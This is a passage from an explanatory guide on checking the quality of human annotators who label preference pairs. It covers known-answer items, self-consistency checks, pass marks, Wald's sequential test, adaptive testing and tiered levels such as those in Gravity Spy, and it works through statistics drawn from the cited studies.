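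*Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) cites earlier research in which skill estimates based on agreement between annotators were almost as accurate as estimates made with all the right answers, and much more accurate than people's ratings of their own reliability.

The method fails when annotators share their mistakes. Suppose four annotators and an expert label 100 pairs, and in 30 of those pairs the longer response contains a subtle error. The four annotators choose the longer response in all 30 and are right about the rest. The expert is right every time. Step 1 accepts the four annotators' answers, step 2 scores them at 100% and the expert at 70%, and step 3 reduces the expert's weight. Further rounds repeat the error. A few known-answer items in which the longer response is flawed would expose the error, because the correct answers to those items don't depend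 on the vote.

Differences of taste cause the same problem. If four people like long responses and a fifth prefers short ones, the method records the fifth person's preferences as errors, even though all five answered honestly.

### How many known-answer items are enough

Every known-answer item takes the place of a real one that the annotator could have labelled. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler worked out the best balance for people who estimate quantities, such as the price of a toaster. In their simplest model, each person answers ℓ items, of which k are known-answer items, and has a constant bias, such as always guessing too low. The project measures the bias on the k items and subtracts it from the person's other answers. The average squared error of the combined estimates is then proportional to

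(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

Using more known-answer items lowers the error by measuring an annotator's bias better, but it also raises the error by leaving fewer real answers. The error is smallest when k, the number of known-answer items, is close to the square root of ℓ, the total number of items. For 100 items, the best number is nine or ten. Using only one, or as many as 50, makes the error about two-thirds larger. Using 20 makes it only about 7% larger, so a project doesn't need to use the exact optimum. If people also differ in how erratic they are, the best number rises to roughly the square root of 3ℓ, or about 17 in 100.

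The researchers tested the rule on two real datasets. In one, 386 people predicted the margins of American football games, and the best number of known-answer items closely matched the theory. In the other, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household products, and the best number was somewhat higher than predicted, though the error from following the rule was small. Every student tended to guess too low, and a few known prices revealed this shared bias, which averaging the students' guesses would not have removed.

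A project can use fewer known-answer items if it also estimates people's biases from the real items, as Dawid and Skene's method does with error rates. The best number of known-answer items is then about the number of answers per person divided by the square root of the total number of real items. With 100 answers per person and 2,500 real items, that is two. This approach depends heavily on the right model. When the researchers simulated biased people and fitted a model without bias, the best number rose to almost half of all items, and the combined approach did worse than scoring people on the known-answer items alone.

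The square-root rule therefore applies when people estimate quantities, each person answers a fixed number of items, and the project first scores people on known-answer items, then uses the scores to correct or weight their other answers. Hettiachchi and colleagues also present it as a rule of thumb for estimation tasks. It doesn't carry over directly to preference pairs, which have no numerical bias to subtract.

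The rule also differs from a gate in its goal, which is to minimise the error of the combined answers. Mistakes about individual annotators partly cancel out in those answers, so ten known-answer items in 100 may be enough, though they are far too few to show whether one annotator with a score of 80% should be kept.

### When careful people disagree

A score against known answers is harder to interpret if careful people disagree about the answers. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer response A to response B, and the reference answer comes from one expert who also has a 70% chance of preferring A. A careful annotator and the expert both choose A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both choose B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They therefore agree 58% of the time, while an annotator who tosses a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time.

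Telling these two annotators apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 420 such pairs. If 95% of careful people prefer the same response, the careful annotator agrees with the expert 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, and about 13 pairs are enough.

The project can also use a better reference, such as the majority choice of a large panel. The careful annotator matches that choice on 70% of the evenly disputed pairs instead of 58%. This reduces the number of pairs needed to about 60, but the project has to pay for the panel.

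Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, a paper they have since revised, build this problem into a model of annotators. Here θ has the same meaning as in the formula for choosing test items. If p is the probability that a careful annotator chooses the first response, and q is the probability that the expert does, then

P(agreement with the expert) = 1/2 + 2θ × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2)

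Setting p and q to 0.7 and θ to 1 gives the 58%. In the model, θ is the same for every pair, so an annotator's effort does not vary by topic.

The researchers then calculated the minimum number of labels an expert must check to tell an acceptable annotator from one who deserves a penalty, for instance one who is careful on 100% of pairs from one who is careful on 80%. This minimum holds for any method of checking, even if the expert knows the exact value of p for every pair. On three of four preference datasets, reducing the errors to a reasonable level took between 100 and 500 checked labels. It took far fewer on the fourth, Skywork, where most pairs have a clear winner.

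The paper gives the example of someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week. Checking several hundred of those pairs every week would make little sense, because the company could pay the experts to do the labelling instead.

### Asking the same question twice

The paper's alternative is a self-consistency check on a random selection of the annotator's pairs. If she guesses, the two answers match half the time. If she is careful, they match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ is the chance that her second answer is no better than a coin toss. Overall,

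P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + θ × (1 − δ) / 2

The score no longer depends on how popular the responses are. An annotator who prefers short answers when most people prefer long ones can still get a perfect score if she applies her preference consistently. The project also needs no expert, though it pays for the repeated labels.

The agreement rate in both checks is (1 + cθ)/2, where c is 1 − δ for the self-consistency check and the average of 4 × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2) for the expert check. The check with the larger c reveals more about θ. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect δ to be small for a careful annotator and use 0.02 as their main value in the part of the paper on pay, which gives a c of 0.98. An expert check on pairs that divide people 70 to 30 has a c of only 0.16.

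The same kind of minimum that the paper calculates for expert checks shows what this means in numbers of items. Suppose r is the agreement rate for an annotator who is careful on 80% of pairs, and t is the rate for one who is careful on all of them. For any test based on n agreements or disagreements, the chances of misjudging the two annotators add up to at least

1/2 × exp(−nD), where D = r × ln(r/t) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − t))

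D measures how different the two annotators' results look. The table's last column gives the smallest n at which this minimum falls to 10%.

| Check | Careful on 80% of pairs | Careful on all pairs | Least number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, people divide 70 to 30 | 56.4% | 58.0% | about 3,070 |
| One expert, people divide 95 to 5 | 82.4% | 90.5% | 52 |
| One expert, people divide 99 to 1 | 88.4% | 98.0% | 15 |
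| Repeated pairs, δ = 0.02 | 89.2% | 99.0% | 10 |

A practical test needs more items than the minimum, for example about 50 repeated pairs when δ is 0.02. The self-consistency check still does much better than an expert check on disputed pairs, but it has almost no advantage on very clear ones. The paper's case against expert checks therefore applies to random samples of an annotator's work and is much weaker for known-answer items that a project picked for their clear answers.

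The paper's tests on real data were simulations, and no annotator labelled anything twice. The researchers used estimates of p from the four datasets to calculate the best an expert could do. For the self-consistency check, they simulated annotators with a chosen θ and δ, 10,000 times for each setting. The self-consistency check had lower error than the expert over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most estimates of p were close to one half. The comparison favoured the expert because it compared an ideal expert with a workable self-consistency test.

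The estimates of p came from reward models adjusted for overconfidence in two of the datasets, GPT-4 scores in another, and average human ratings in another, rather than from counts of people's choices. More importantly, the simulations assumed the values of δ, and the method's advantage depends on them.

### How stable preferences are

A 70 to 30 split can arise in two ways. In the first, 70% of people firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, so each person repeats her choice and δ is close to zero. In the second, everyone is undecided and chooses A 70% of the time. A careful annotator then repeats her own choice only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, exactly as often as she would agree with the expert, so the self-consistency check loses its advantage.

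*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of how consistently people judge actual preference pairs. Participants compared two responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called the response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

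Even if all ten people were fully careful, 68% agreement implies a δ of 0.64, far above 0.02. At that δ, the minimum number of repeated pairs in the table would rise from 10 to about 550, and the self-consistency check would be more informative than a single expert only on pairs that divide careful people more evenly than 80 to 20.

The figure is rough. The Wilson interval for 51 out of 75 is 57% to 77%, and the true uncertainty is larger because only ten people gave the answers. Participants could also rate the two responses as about the same, which lowers the rate of exact repeats and makes δ look larger than it would with a forced choice, and some participants may have been careless. Still, preferences would have to be far more stable than this for the paper's favourable numbers to apply.

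Judgements of similarity may be steadier. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some of the pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. Their ratings were highly consistent, but people can judge similarity without deciding which response they prefer. On questions of value, Ghafouri and colleagues cite research from 1964 that found only a weak relationship between people's answers to the same political questions at different times.

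A low consistency score may mean that the annotator is careless or that the repeated pairs are close calls. A project can reduce this ambiguity by repeating only pairs on which she first expressed a strong preference. It should also leave enough time for her to forget her first answer, or it may test her memory instead.

### Consistently wrong

However stable her answers are, an annotator with a firm misconception still passes the self-consistency check.

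The mistake can also lie in how an annotator interprets the criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues describe annotators who understand "helpful" differently, one as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each may answer very consistently while judging something other than what the project intended. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest detecting this by asking annotators how they interpret the criteria, or by testing statistically whether particular items work differently for different groups of people.

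Careless annotators can also be consistent. *How Humans Help LLMs* models a careless annotator as someone who picks at random, but a person in a hurry may find it easier to follow a rule. If she always marks the longer response, she will give the same answer every time a pair is repeated and look perfectly careful, even if the project reverses the order of the responses. If she always marks the first response, she will also pass unless the order is reversed, in which case she will contradict herself every time.

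Known-answer items with long, flawed responses catch a habit of choosing the longer response, which repeated items miss, so the two checks work best together. An annotator who does badly on both is probably guessing. One who repeats her answers reliably but misses clear known-answer items is more likely to have misunderstood something or to be following a rule, and a project can often find out which by asking her to explain a few of her choices.

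## Setting the pass mark and deciding when to stop testing

A gate can admit an annotator whose work isn't good enough (a false pass) or turn away one whose work is good enough (a false fail). Raising the pass mark reduces false passes but increases false fails. To reduce both, a project needs better test items or more of them.

### Seven out of ten

Suppose half the applicants to a project judge 60% of pairs correctly and the other half judge 80% correctly. Each applicant answers ten known-answer items, and the project admits anyone who gets at least seven right. An applicant with accuracy p gets exactly k items right with probability

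C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from ten. Adding up the probabilities for 7, 8, 9 and 10 gives a 38% chance of passing for the weaker applicants and 88% for the stronger ones.

Out of 200 applicants, 100 of each kind, the project therefore admits about 38 weaker and 88 stronger ones, or 63% of the total. Their average accuracy is (38 × 60% + 88 × 80%) / 126, or about 74%, compared with 70% without a test. The project has turned away more than a third of its applicants to gain four percentage points, and how much this gain matters depends on how label errors affect the reward model.

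The table shows what happens with other pass marks, and with a test five times as long.

| Pass mark | Weaker applicants who pass | Stronger applicants who fail | Applicants admitted | Average accuracy of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 out of 10 | 63% | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| 7 out of 10 | 38% | 12% | 63% | 74% |
| 8 out of 10 | 17% | 32% | 42% | 76% |
| 9 out of 10 | 5% | 62% | 21% | 78% |
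| 35 out of 50 | 10% | 3% | 53% | 78% |

The results also depend on who applies. If only one applicant in five is 80% accurate, the 7-out-of-10 rule admits more weak annotators than strong ones, and the average accuracy of everyone admitted is 67%.

### Why people do worse after passing

Annotators who pass with 7 or more out of 10 average 81% on the test but 74% on later work, even if they all work as carefully as before. The weaker annotators among them passed through lucky guesses, averaging 76% on the test, and their luck doesn't carry over to the next batch. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

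Annotators who failed the test scored 51% on average but would have been right on 63% of later pairs, so their scores understated their accuracy.

Selecting people by their test scores would by itself produce a fall in accuracy from 81% to 74% after admission, even if nobody became careless. Some people may also relax once they have been admitted. To find out, the project should compare later work with a second set of known-answer items given after admission, since nobody was selected on those scores. It also shouldn't quote the original test scores of the people it admitted as the accuracy of its labels, because selection inflates those scores.

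An annotator who scores exactly 7 is slightly more likely to be weak than strong, so her expected accuracy is about 70%, the same as an untested applicant's. For someone with a perfect score, it is 79%. A project that can add a few more test items should give them to the people who score near the pass mark.

### Choosing the pass mark

Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, looked at three research projects that had paid annotators to label relations between things mentioned in a text. The projects set pass marks of 67%, 80% and 85%, and the share of known-answer items in the work ranged from 13% to 30%. None of the three explained how to calculate these figures, and according to Bragg and colleagues, people usually choose them by instinct.

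A more principled approach is to decide how much harm a wrong label does. Bragg and colleagues give each correct label one point and ask the project to name the lowest accuracy, a, at which labels are still worth having. The penalty for a wrong label is then

a / (1 − a)

so that an annotator with exactly that accuracy earns zero on average. If a is 75%, each wrong label costs three points. An annotator with 80% accuracy earns 0.2 points per label and one with 60% accuracy loses 0.6, so a false pass costs three times as much per label as a false fail.

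In the ten-item example, the best pass mark for a given group of applicants is 9 when a is 75%. A pass mark of 7 loses points, because the people it admits average less than 75%. If a is 65%, the best pass mark drops to 6, and 7 is almost as good. A project that wants 75% accuracy therefore can't get it simply by requiring 75% on a short test.

### Wald's sequential test

In a fixed-length test, everyone answers the same number of questions, even when the first few answers have made the result fairly clear. The statistician Abraham Wald developed an alternative for industrial quality control and set it out in full in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His method compares two explanations of the answers so far and ends the test as soon as one is much more likely than the other.

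Suppose a project wants to admit annotators who are 90% accurate and reject those who are 70% accurate, with a 5% chance of error in each case. It keeps a running ratio for each applicant:

1. The ratio starts at 1.
2. After a correct answer, the project multiplies it by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29.
3. After a wrong answer, it multiplies the ratio by 0.1 / 0.3, or one third.
4. The applicant passes if the ratio reaches 19 and fails if it falls to 1/19. Otherwise she gets another item.

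The limit of 19 is 0.95 / 0.05, the chance that a good annotator passes divided by the chance that a bad one does. Twelve correct answers in a row raise the ratio to about 20, so an applicant can pass after 12 items. Three wrong answers in a row lower it to 1/27, so she can fail after three. One wrong answer cancels 4.4 correct ones. If she gives one wrong answer before reaching 12 correct, she needs 17 correct answers in all.

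A fixed test with the same error limits needs 41 items and a pass mark of 34. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test needs an average of about 23 items for an annotator who is 90% accurate and 17 for one who is 70% accurate. The real averages are a little higher because the last answer usually moves the likelihood ratio past the stopping threshold rather than exactly to it.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. Researchers are still studying how many observations it saves over a fixed-length test. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, derive precise bounds on the saving when evidence arrives continuously. In that setting, the standard formulas give a saving of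 about half when both error rates are 5%.

The project can also treat the two errors differently. To cut false passes to 1%, it would raise the upper limit to 95. An applicant would then need 19 straight correct answers to pass, but would still fail after three straight wrong answers.

The proof applies only to applicants with one of the two chosen accuracies. Someone who is right 81% of the time passes about half the time, but because her correct and wrong answers roughly cancel out, she needs over 30 items on average and sometimes many more than the fixed test would have given her. A project should therefore cap the number of items.

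Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best stopping rule under such a cap for a related problem, deciding when a project has collected enough labels for one item. Their rule minimises the chance of a wrong decision plus a fixed cost per label. The two limits never move apart and may move closer together as the cap approaches, so weaker evidence can be enough to stop near the end. The researchers suggest that the method could be extended to mastery tests in education, which classify people by whether they have mastered a subject.

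The simple test also assumes that all items are equally hard. If the first three are difficult, a good annotator may fail before she sees one of ordinary difficulty. One solution is to use the item response formula from the previous section to give each item its own multipliers. With the ordinary annotator and the expert in that section's example, a candidate could prove herself an expert with seven straight correct answers on hard items. On easy items she would need 130, because ordinary annotators get almost all of them right too.

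But one wrong answer on an easy item, even a misplaced click, would multiply her ratio by just under 1/19 and could fail her immediately. A project that uses item-specific multipliers should add a small chance of a slip to both sides of the comparison, so that a single mistake does much less damage.

### When a test costs more than it saves

Suppose a project pays for every answer, including test answers, and considers labels worth having if they are at least 65% accurate. In the example where half the applicants are 60% accurate and half are 80% accurate, labels from untested annotators are worth an average of 0.14 points each. Labels from annotators who pass the 7-out-of-10 test are worth 0.26, but the project has to pay for every applicant's ten test answers.

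If annotators leave after 30 answers, including the test, the two approaches yield about the same per paid answer. If they stay for 100, testing yields about 50% more. This calculation assumes the project can always find more applicants at no cost. If the project doesn't pay applicants for the entry test, its figures look better, but only because the applicants bear the cost.

Bragg and colleagues built a program that makes this trade-off for each annotator. Before each question, it chooses whether to give her a known-answer item, give her real work, or dismiss her and hire a replacement. Their model assumes that annotators are either skilled or unskilled, and that they all start out diligent but may leave or lapse into random guessing after any question. The program can't observe skill or diligence, so it estimates the probability of each possibility and updates its estimates when the annotator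 answers a known-answer item.

To plan well, the program has to estimate, as it runs, how many applicants are skilled, how accurate each group is, and how often people leave or lapse. Learning from scratch would waste money and dismiss good annotators, so the program starts with a fixed testing rule supplied by the project. It switches to its own plan once it has data on enough people.

In simulations, the learned plan usually began with a run of known-answer items, then placed one in every batch of about six questions. If the annotator got that item wrong, the program gave her more known-answer items before deciding whether to dismiss her. When simulated annotators never lapsed, the best plan did all its testing at the start.

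The researchers also tried the program on stored answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each of three datasets, annotators had matched a name in a sentence to the right Wikipedia entry. The researchers knew all the correct answers, so they could treat any question as a test item and replay the answers under different rules. They set *a* to 85%, so each error subtracts 5.7 points. They compared the program with a policy of no testing and with a fixed rule that gave everyone seven test items at the start and dismissed anyone who missed more than one.

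| Dataset | Policy | Labels collected | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinWiki | Adaptive testing | 2,656 | 90.8% | 1,018 |
| LinWiki | Seven items at the start | 2,895 | 87.5% | 482 |
| LinWiki | No testing | 3,857 | 79.8% | −1,347 |
| Rajpal | Adaptive testing | 6,867 | 87.7% | 1,215 |
| Rajpal | Seven items at the start | 7,629 | 86.8% | 903 |
| Rajpal | No testing | 8,885 | 84.9% | −62 |
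| LinTag | Adaptive testing | 1,253 | 79.6% | −440 |
| LinTag | Seven items at the start | 2,842 | 78.4% | −1,251 |
| LinTag | No testing | 3,999 | 76.3% | −2,320 |

The paper's headline result is a 111% gain in points on LinWiki, from 482 to 1,018, but accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points, from 87.5% to 90.8%. The gain in points is larger because points depend on how far accuracy exceeds 85%, and 90.8% is more than twice as far above that threshold as 87.5%. The comparison with no testing is more impressive, since adaptive testing cut the number of wrong labels on LinWiki from about 780 to 240, though it also produced about 670 fewer correct ones.

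The gains were smaller on Rajpal, where less accurate annotators tended to leave early on their own. Testing can select good annotators only if enough of them apply, and on LinTag, where few answers came from people above 85% accuracy, no policy reached the target.

The fixed rule was also a fairly weak baseline. An annotator who is right 80% of the time has a 58% chance of missing no more than one of seven items, and the rule includes no later tests. A longer entry test or Wald's test might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers didn't try either. The reported differences are statistically significant over 200 replays, but the replays reuse the same people's answers, so they provide little evidence of how much the result would vary with new annotators. The researchers also shuffled the order of the answers, which removed any decline in care over time, and reused annotators when the program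 ran out of replacements.

Bragg and colleagues say their method works only for questions with objective answers. A project could use it with preference pairs chosen for their clear answers, but it would then control accuracy only on pairs of that kind.

### Reliable labels without a test

Instead of testing annotators, a project can deal with unreliable ones by giving each item to several people and combining their answers. In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2013) asked how many answers per item this takes. In their model, each annotator has a fixed accuracy p on every two-choice item, completes one batch and never returns.

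Their method assigns items to batches at random before anyone starts work. Afterwards, it estimates each annotator's reliability from their agreement with other annotators, much as Dawid and Skene's method does, and weights their answers accordingly. The project doesn't have to find good annotators in advance or keep them on.

The number of answers needed per item grows in proportion to

(1/q) × ln(1/ε)

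where ε is the share of final answers that may be wrong and q is the average of (2p − 1)² across annotators. An annotator who always guesses adds nothing to q, and one who is always right adds the most. Karger and colleagues proved that, for the least favourable crowd with a given q, no method can improve on this growth rate, even if it chooses each new batch in light of all the answers so far.

That result depends on the assumption that annotators are "fleeting". If a project can't recognise a good annotator or give her more work, it gains little from discovering that she is good. Karger and colleagues accept that a project with identifiable, reusable annotators could do much better by finding the best ones and relying on them. They conclude that a good reputation system is essential for getting the full benefit of adaptive methods.

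Mixing known-answer items into the work doesn't change the growth rate either, since the limit holds even for someone who knows every annotator's exact accuracy. It may still reduce the number of answers needed by a constant factor. Entry tests can help more directly, by raising q. In the 7-out-of-10 example, q rises from 0.20 among applicants to 0.26 among those admitted, so by this formula the project needs about 24% fewer answers per item. But Karger and colleagues point out that an entry test can't guarantee effort afterwards, and that nobody can stop an annotator from opening a new account. An annotator with 60% accuracy, who passes 38% of the time, has a 62% chance of passing at least once in two attempts.

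The theory is much less precise about actual numbers. With q at 0.20 and a target error rate of 5%, the paper's guarantee for its method requires about 590 answers per item, while its lower limit for any method that assigns all the work in advance is about six. In practice the method does far better than the guarantee. The researchers asked 28 people on Mechanical Turk to judge which of two colours was closer to a third, for 50 sets of colours. When they drew smaller samples from the answers, their method began to beat majority voting at around eight answers per item.

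A project that collects one label per preference pair can't use this approach, because it has no other answers to compare. The approach also needs fairly large batches. If each person answers only a few items, the project can't learn how reliable that person is, and the number of answers needed grows with 1/q² instead of 1/q. Bragg (2018), in *Self-Improving Crowdsourcing*, similarly objects that methods based on agreement can't quickly remove a bad annotator and don't work when people leave after a few jobs.

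Karger and colleagues suggest that a project can define the correct answer to an item with no known answer as the one most of the crowd would choose. On preference pairs, their method then counts honest minority tastes as errors, as Dawid and Skene's does.

A gate is therefore most justified when annotators stay for weeks and the project can control who gets the work. Ten test items are then a tiny share of each annotator's answers, and passing a poor annotator by mistake can add hundreds of wrong labels. If most people leave after one batch, the project may do better to shorten the test and spend the money on having second and third annotators label the same items.

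## Moving annotators from easier to harder tasks

A progressive gate controls both who may work on a project and which tasks each person gets, whereas a single gate gives everyone who passes the same mix of items. The project sorts its tasks by difficulty, starts newcomers on easy ones and tells them about their mistakes. Annotators move up when they meet a mastery rule, a test showing that they can handle their current level, and move down if their results get bad enough. CrowdFlower's three levels were a coarse version of this.

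Levels can improve labels by sending hard items to people who were already good at them (selection) or by making people better at the work (learning). The evidence for selection is much stronger, though the two effects often can't be separated in studies of levels.

### Where skill matters

Abraham, Alonso and colleagues at Microsoft measured how much skill matters on different items (*How Many Workers to Ask?*, 2014). They used 250,000 answers that 3,000 people gave to 2,700 multiple-choice items on the company's in-house labelling platform. They counted the majority answer as correct, then sorted the annotators into nine equal groups by error rate and the items into nine equal groups by how often people got them wrong.

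The table shows how many more errors three of the groups made than the best group did on the same items, in percentage points.

| Items | Second-best annotators | Middle group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest ninth | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Middle ninth | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| Hardest ninth | 19 | 29 | 50 |

On the easiest items it hardly matters who does the work. On the hardest, even the second-best group does far worse than the best.

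Suppose a project has equal numbers of the easiest and hardest items, and equal numbers of annotators from the best and middle groups. If it assigns items at random, its error rate is 7.5 points higher than if the best annotators did everything. If it gives the hard items to the best annotators and the easy ones to the middle group, the difference falls to half a point, without hiring or training anybody. The reduction is smaller when the items are closer in difficulty, and is under two points with the fourth and sixth groups of items.

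These figures probably overstate the gaps. The researchers used the same answers to rank annotators and to compare the groups, so some annotators reached the best group partly by luck. The majority answer is also least trustworthy on hard items.

To match people with items, a project has to know which items are hard. Abraham and colleagues treat an item as probably hard if many people have answered and there is still no clear winner, and their method then gives more weight to the better annotators. That doesn't help a project that collects one label per pair. In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019) instead trained a program to predict which biomedical texts would be difficult to label. Sending those texts to experts worked well. Leaving them out of the training data also improved the model slightly. A project without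 experts could do that too, though its model would learn nothing from the hard cases.

### Deciding when someone has mastered a level

The simplest mastery rule is a pass mark, such as nine correct answers on the last ten items. It has the usual weaknesses of a short test and does not account for an annotator's improvement.

Bayesian knowledge tracing does. Albert Corbett and John Anderson proposed it in 1994 for tutoring software. It assumes that a learner either has or hasn't mastered a skill, and it updates L, the probability that she has, after every answer. Besides a starting value for L, it needs three numbers:

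- g, the chance of a right answer without mastery (a guess)
- s, the chance of a wrong answer despite mastery (a slip)
- t, the chance that someone who hasn't mastered the skill learns it after an item

The update takes two steps. The first revises L in light of the answer:

after a correct answer, L′ = L × (1 − s) / [L × (1 − s) + (1 − L) × g]

after a wrong answer, L′ = L × s / [L × s + (1 − L) × (1 − g)]

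The second allows for learning:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′) × t

Suppose an annotator starts with a 30% chance of having mastered a type of preference pair. Guessing succeeds half the time, so g is 0.5, and the project sets both s and t to 0.1. After one correct answer, L′ is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.35), or 43.5%, and the learning step raises it to 49.2%. If the annotator keeps answering correctly, the estimate passes 95% at the sixth item.

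| Correct answers in a row | Estimated chance of mastery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% |
| 1 | 49.2% |
| 2 | 67.2% |
| 3 | 80.8% |
| 4 | 89.5% |
| 5 | 94.5% |
| 6 | 97.2% |

If the annotator misses the fourth item, she needs five more correct answers in a row to be promoted. With 20 possible answers per item instead of two, the chance of guessing correctly (g) would be about 0.05, and two correct answers would be enough.

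Without the learning step, this is a form of Wald's test. A correct answer multiplies the odds of mastery by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, and a wrong one multiplies them by 0.2. Six correct answers would then raise the probability of mastery to only 93.6%, so promotion after six items depends partly on the assumption that people learn.

Unlike knowledge tracing, Wald's test also has a limit at which applicants fail. Under knowledge tracing, somebody who guesses every time has a 1.6% chance of passing after six items, but if she keeps going, she will eventually pass on a lucky run, after about 100 items on average. A project should therefore limit the number of attempts. An annotator whose accuracy stays at 75% passes after only about 15 items, because the model has just two categories, guessers and masters, and her answers fit a master's 90% accuracy better than guessing.

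The project can set a lower threshold for demotion, such as 80%, so that people don't move up and down after every mistake. An annotator who has just passed with six correct answers drops to 89% after one mistake and 65% after two. But if she first gives 12 correct answers, she can miss the next four and still be at 85%. The model doesn't account for forgetting or for carelessness that sets in later, so a project that uses it for demotion should count only recent answers.

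Corbett and Anderson promoted learners at 95% but gave no specific reason for this figure, as Crowston, Østerlund and colleagues (2019) note in *Knowledge Tracing to Model Learning in Online Citizen Science Projects*. A project would do better to base the threshold on the harm a wrong label would do at the next level, as Bragg and colleagues do for an entry test.

### Gravity Spy

The best-documented system of levels is in Gravity Spy, a volunteer project that helps scientists at the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO. LIGO's detectors pick up brief bursts of noise, called glitches, that can hide or imitate a real signal. Volunteers look at a picture of each glitch and choose its type.

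The design paper *Gravity Spy* (2016) explains that a computer model chooses the pictures newcomers see. At Level 1, almost all of them are clear examples of two distinctive types, blips and whistles, and the volunteer chooses between these and "none of the above". Level 2 has six options, Level 3 has ten and Level 4 has 20. Some of the pictures are known-answer items that the project's scientists have already classified. After answering one, the volunteer sees the scientists' answer, and her running score on these items determines when she moves up.

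Beginners mostly classify real data, which matters because many newcomers leave early. Crowston, Østerlund and Lee point out in *Blending Machine and Human Learning Processes* that if a project puts newcomers through separate training, it loses the only work many of them would have done.

Jackson, Østerlund and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching Citizen Scientists to Categorize Glitches using Machine Learning Guided Training*, tested the levels in a randomised experiment. Some newcomers started at Level 1, while the others received the whole tutorial and all 20 options at once. The researchers measured accuracy on known-answer items for 386 volunteers, 246 with levels and 140 without.

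| | With levels | All options at once |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at all levels | 90% (115 people) | 54% (46 people) |
| Accuracy with 20 options | 56% (15 people) | 46% (45 people) |
| Average pictures classified | 228 | 121 |

The headline result is the rise from 54% to 90% (60% to 95% in the paper's running text). Nesta's *Using deep learning to personalise and improve training of volunteers* repeats it as an increase in the quality of classifications. But most volunteers in the levels group chose among three, six or ten options, while the other group usually had 20. Random guessing is right a third of the time with three options and 5% of the time with 20. When Jackson and colleagues compared the groups with 20 options each, the gap shrank from 36 points to 10.

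Even the 10-point difference reflects both selection and learning. Of the 222 volunteers who started at Level 1, only 30 reached Level 4, and 15 of those saw known-answer items there. Those 15 had earned three promotions, whereas the people they were compared with had not passed any test.

This comparison can't show how much anyone learned, because selection alone could have produced the gap. If the levels taught volunteers nothing and only kept the most accurate 14%, and accuracy followed a bell curve, that group would beat the average by about 1.6 standard deviations. A standard deviation of just over six points would then produce the whole gap. Many volunteers probably left because they lost interest, though, which would make the selection weaker.

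The researchers argue that flaws in their experiment, such as 18 people in the comparison group also trying Level 1, make the true effect look smaller. That is a fair point, but it doesn't solve the problem of comparing promoted volunteers with everybody else. To solve it, the project would have to give both groups the same final test, including the people who never earned promotion, and a project that pays its annotators could pay them to take it.

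The evidence that levels keep people interested is better, because it covers everyone the system recorded in each group. With levels, 90% of volunteers classified at least one picture, compared with 71% without them. The averages of 228 and 121 are less reliable, since a few very active people did much of the work. Paid annotators also have other reasons to stay.

### What the volunteers already knew

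Crowston and colleagues fitted knowledge tracing to about a million Gravity Spy classifications by 10,655 volunteers. They fitted a second version, which judges volunteers by whether they agree with the computer model, to about half as many classifications.

| Estimate | Judged against the accepted answer | Judged against the computer model |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery at the start | 83% | 84% |
| Learning per item | 31% | 9% |
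| Guessing right without mastery | 30% | 53% |
| Slips | 4% | 2% |

Both versions suggest that most volunteers could recognise a given type of glitch from the start. Their estimates of how fast the rest learned differ greatly, because the version in the right-hand column attributes more of the early correct answers to guessing. A run of correct answers can come from learning, luck or existing skill, and it is hard to tell which from the answers alone.

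The starting value also strongly affects promotion. If the annotator in the worked example had started at 84% instead of 30%, two correct answers would have taken her past 95%. A project that expects its recruits to be good will therefore promote them after very little evidence.

Having to master many skills at once causes the opposite problem. Crowston and colleagues simulated promotions from the volunteers' recorded answers, requiring a 99% chance of mastery for each type of glitch. About 89% of the 12,986 volunteers reached Level 2 and 17% reached Level 4, but only one completed Level 4, which introduced 12 new types. Volunteers were held back mainly by the time it took to see enough examples of every type, and the project has since split the level in two. A preference project that tracked arithmetic, programming, medicine and law separately would have the same problem unless it let people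 advance in one subject at a time.

### Improvement after feedback

Paid annotators in *VQA Therapy* (Chen, Anjum and Gurari, 2023) appeared to learn as they worked. They outlined the part of a photograph that supports an answer to a question about it. The researchers trained each candidate in a one-on-one video call, set a qualifying test and hired 20 people. Over the first three days, they inspected ten random tasks from each person at least three times and gave feedback. Twelve annotators passed the first inspection without issues, 18 had passed after the second and all 20 after the third.

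The annotators may well have learned from the feedback, but they were also getting practice and knew that someone was checking, and no group worked without feedback for comparison. Chance could also explain part of the pattern. If one clean inspection was enough to pass, and each annotator always had a 60% chance of a clean inspection, about 12 would have passed at the first inspection, 17 by the second and 19 by the third.

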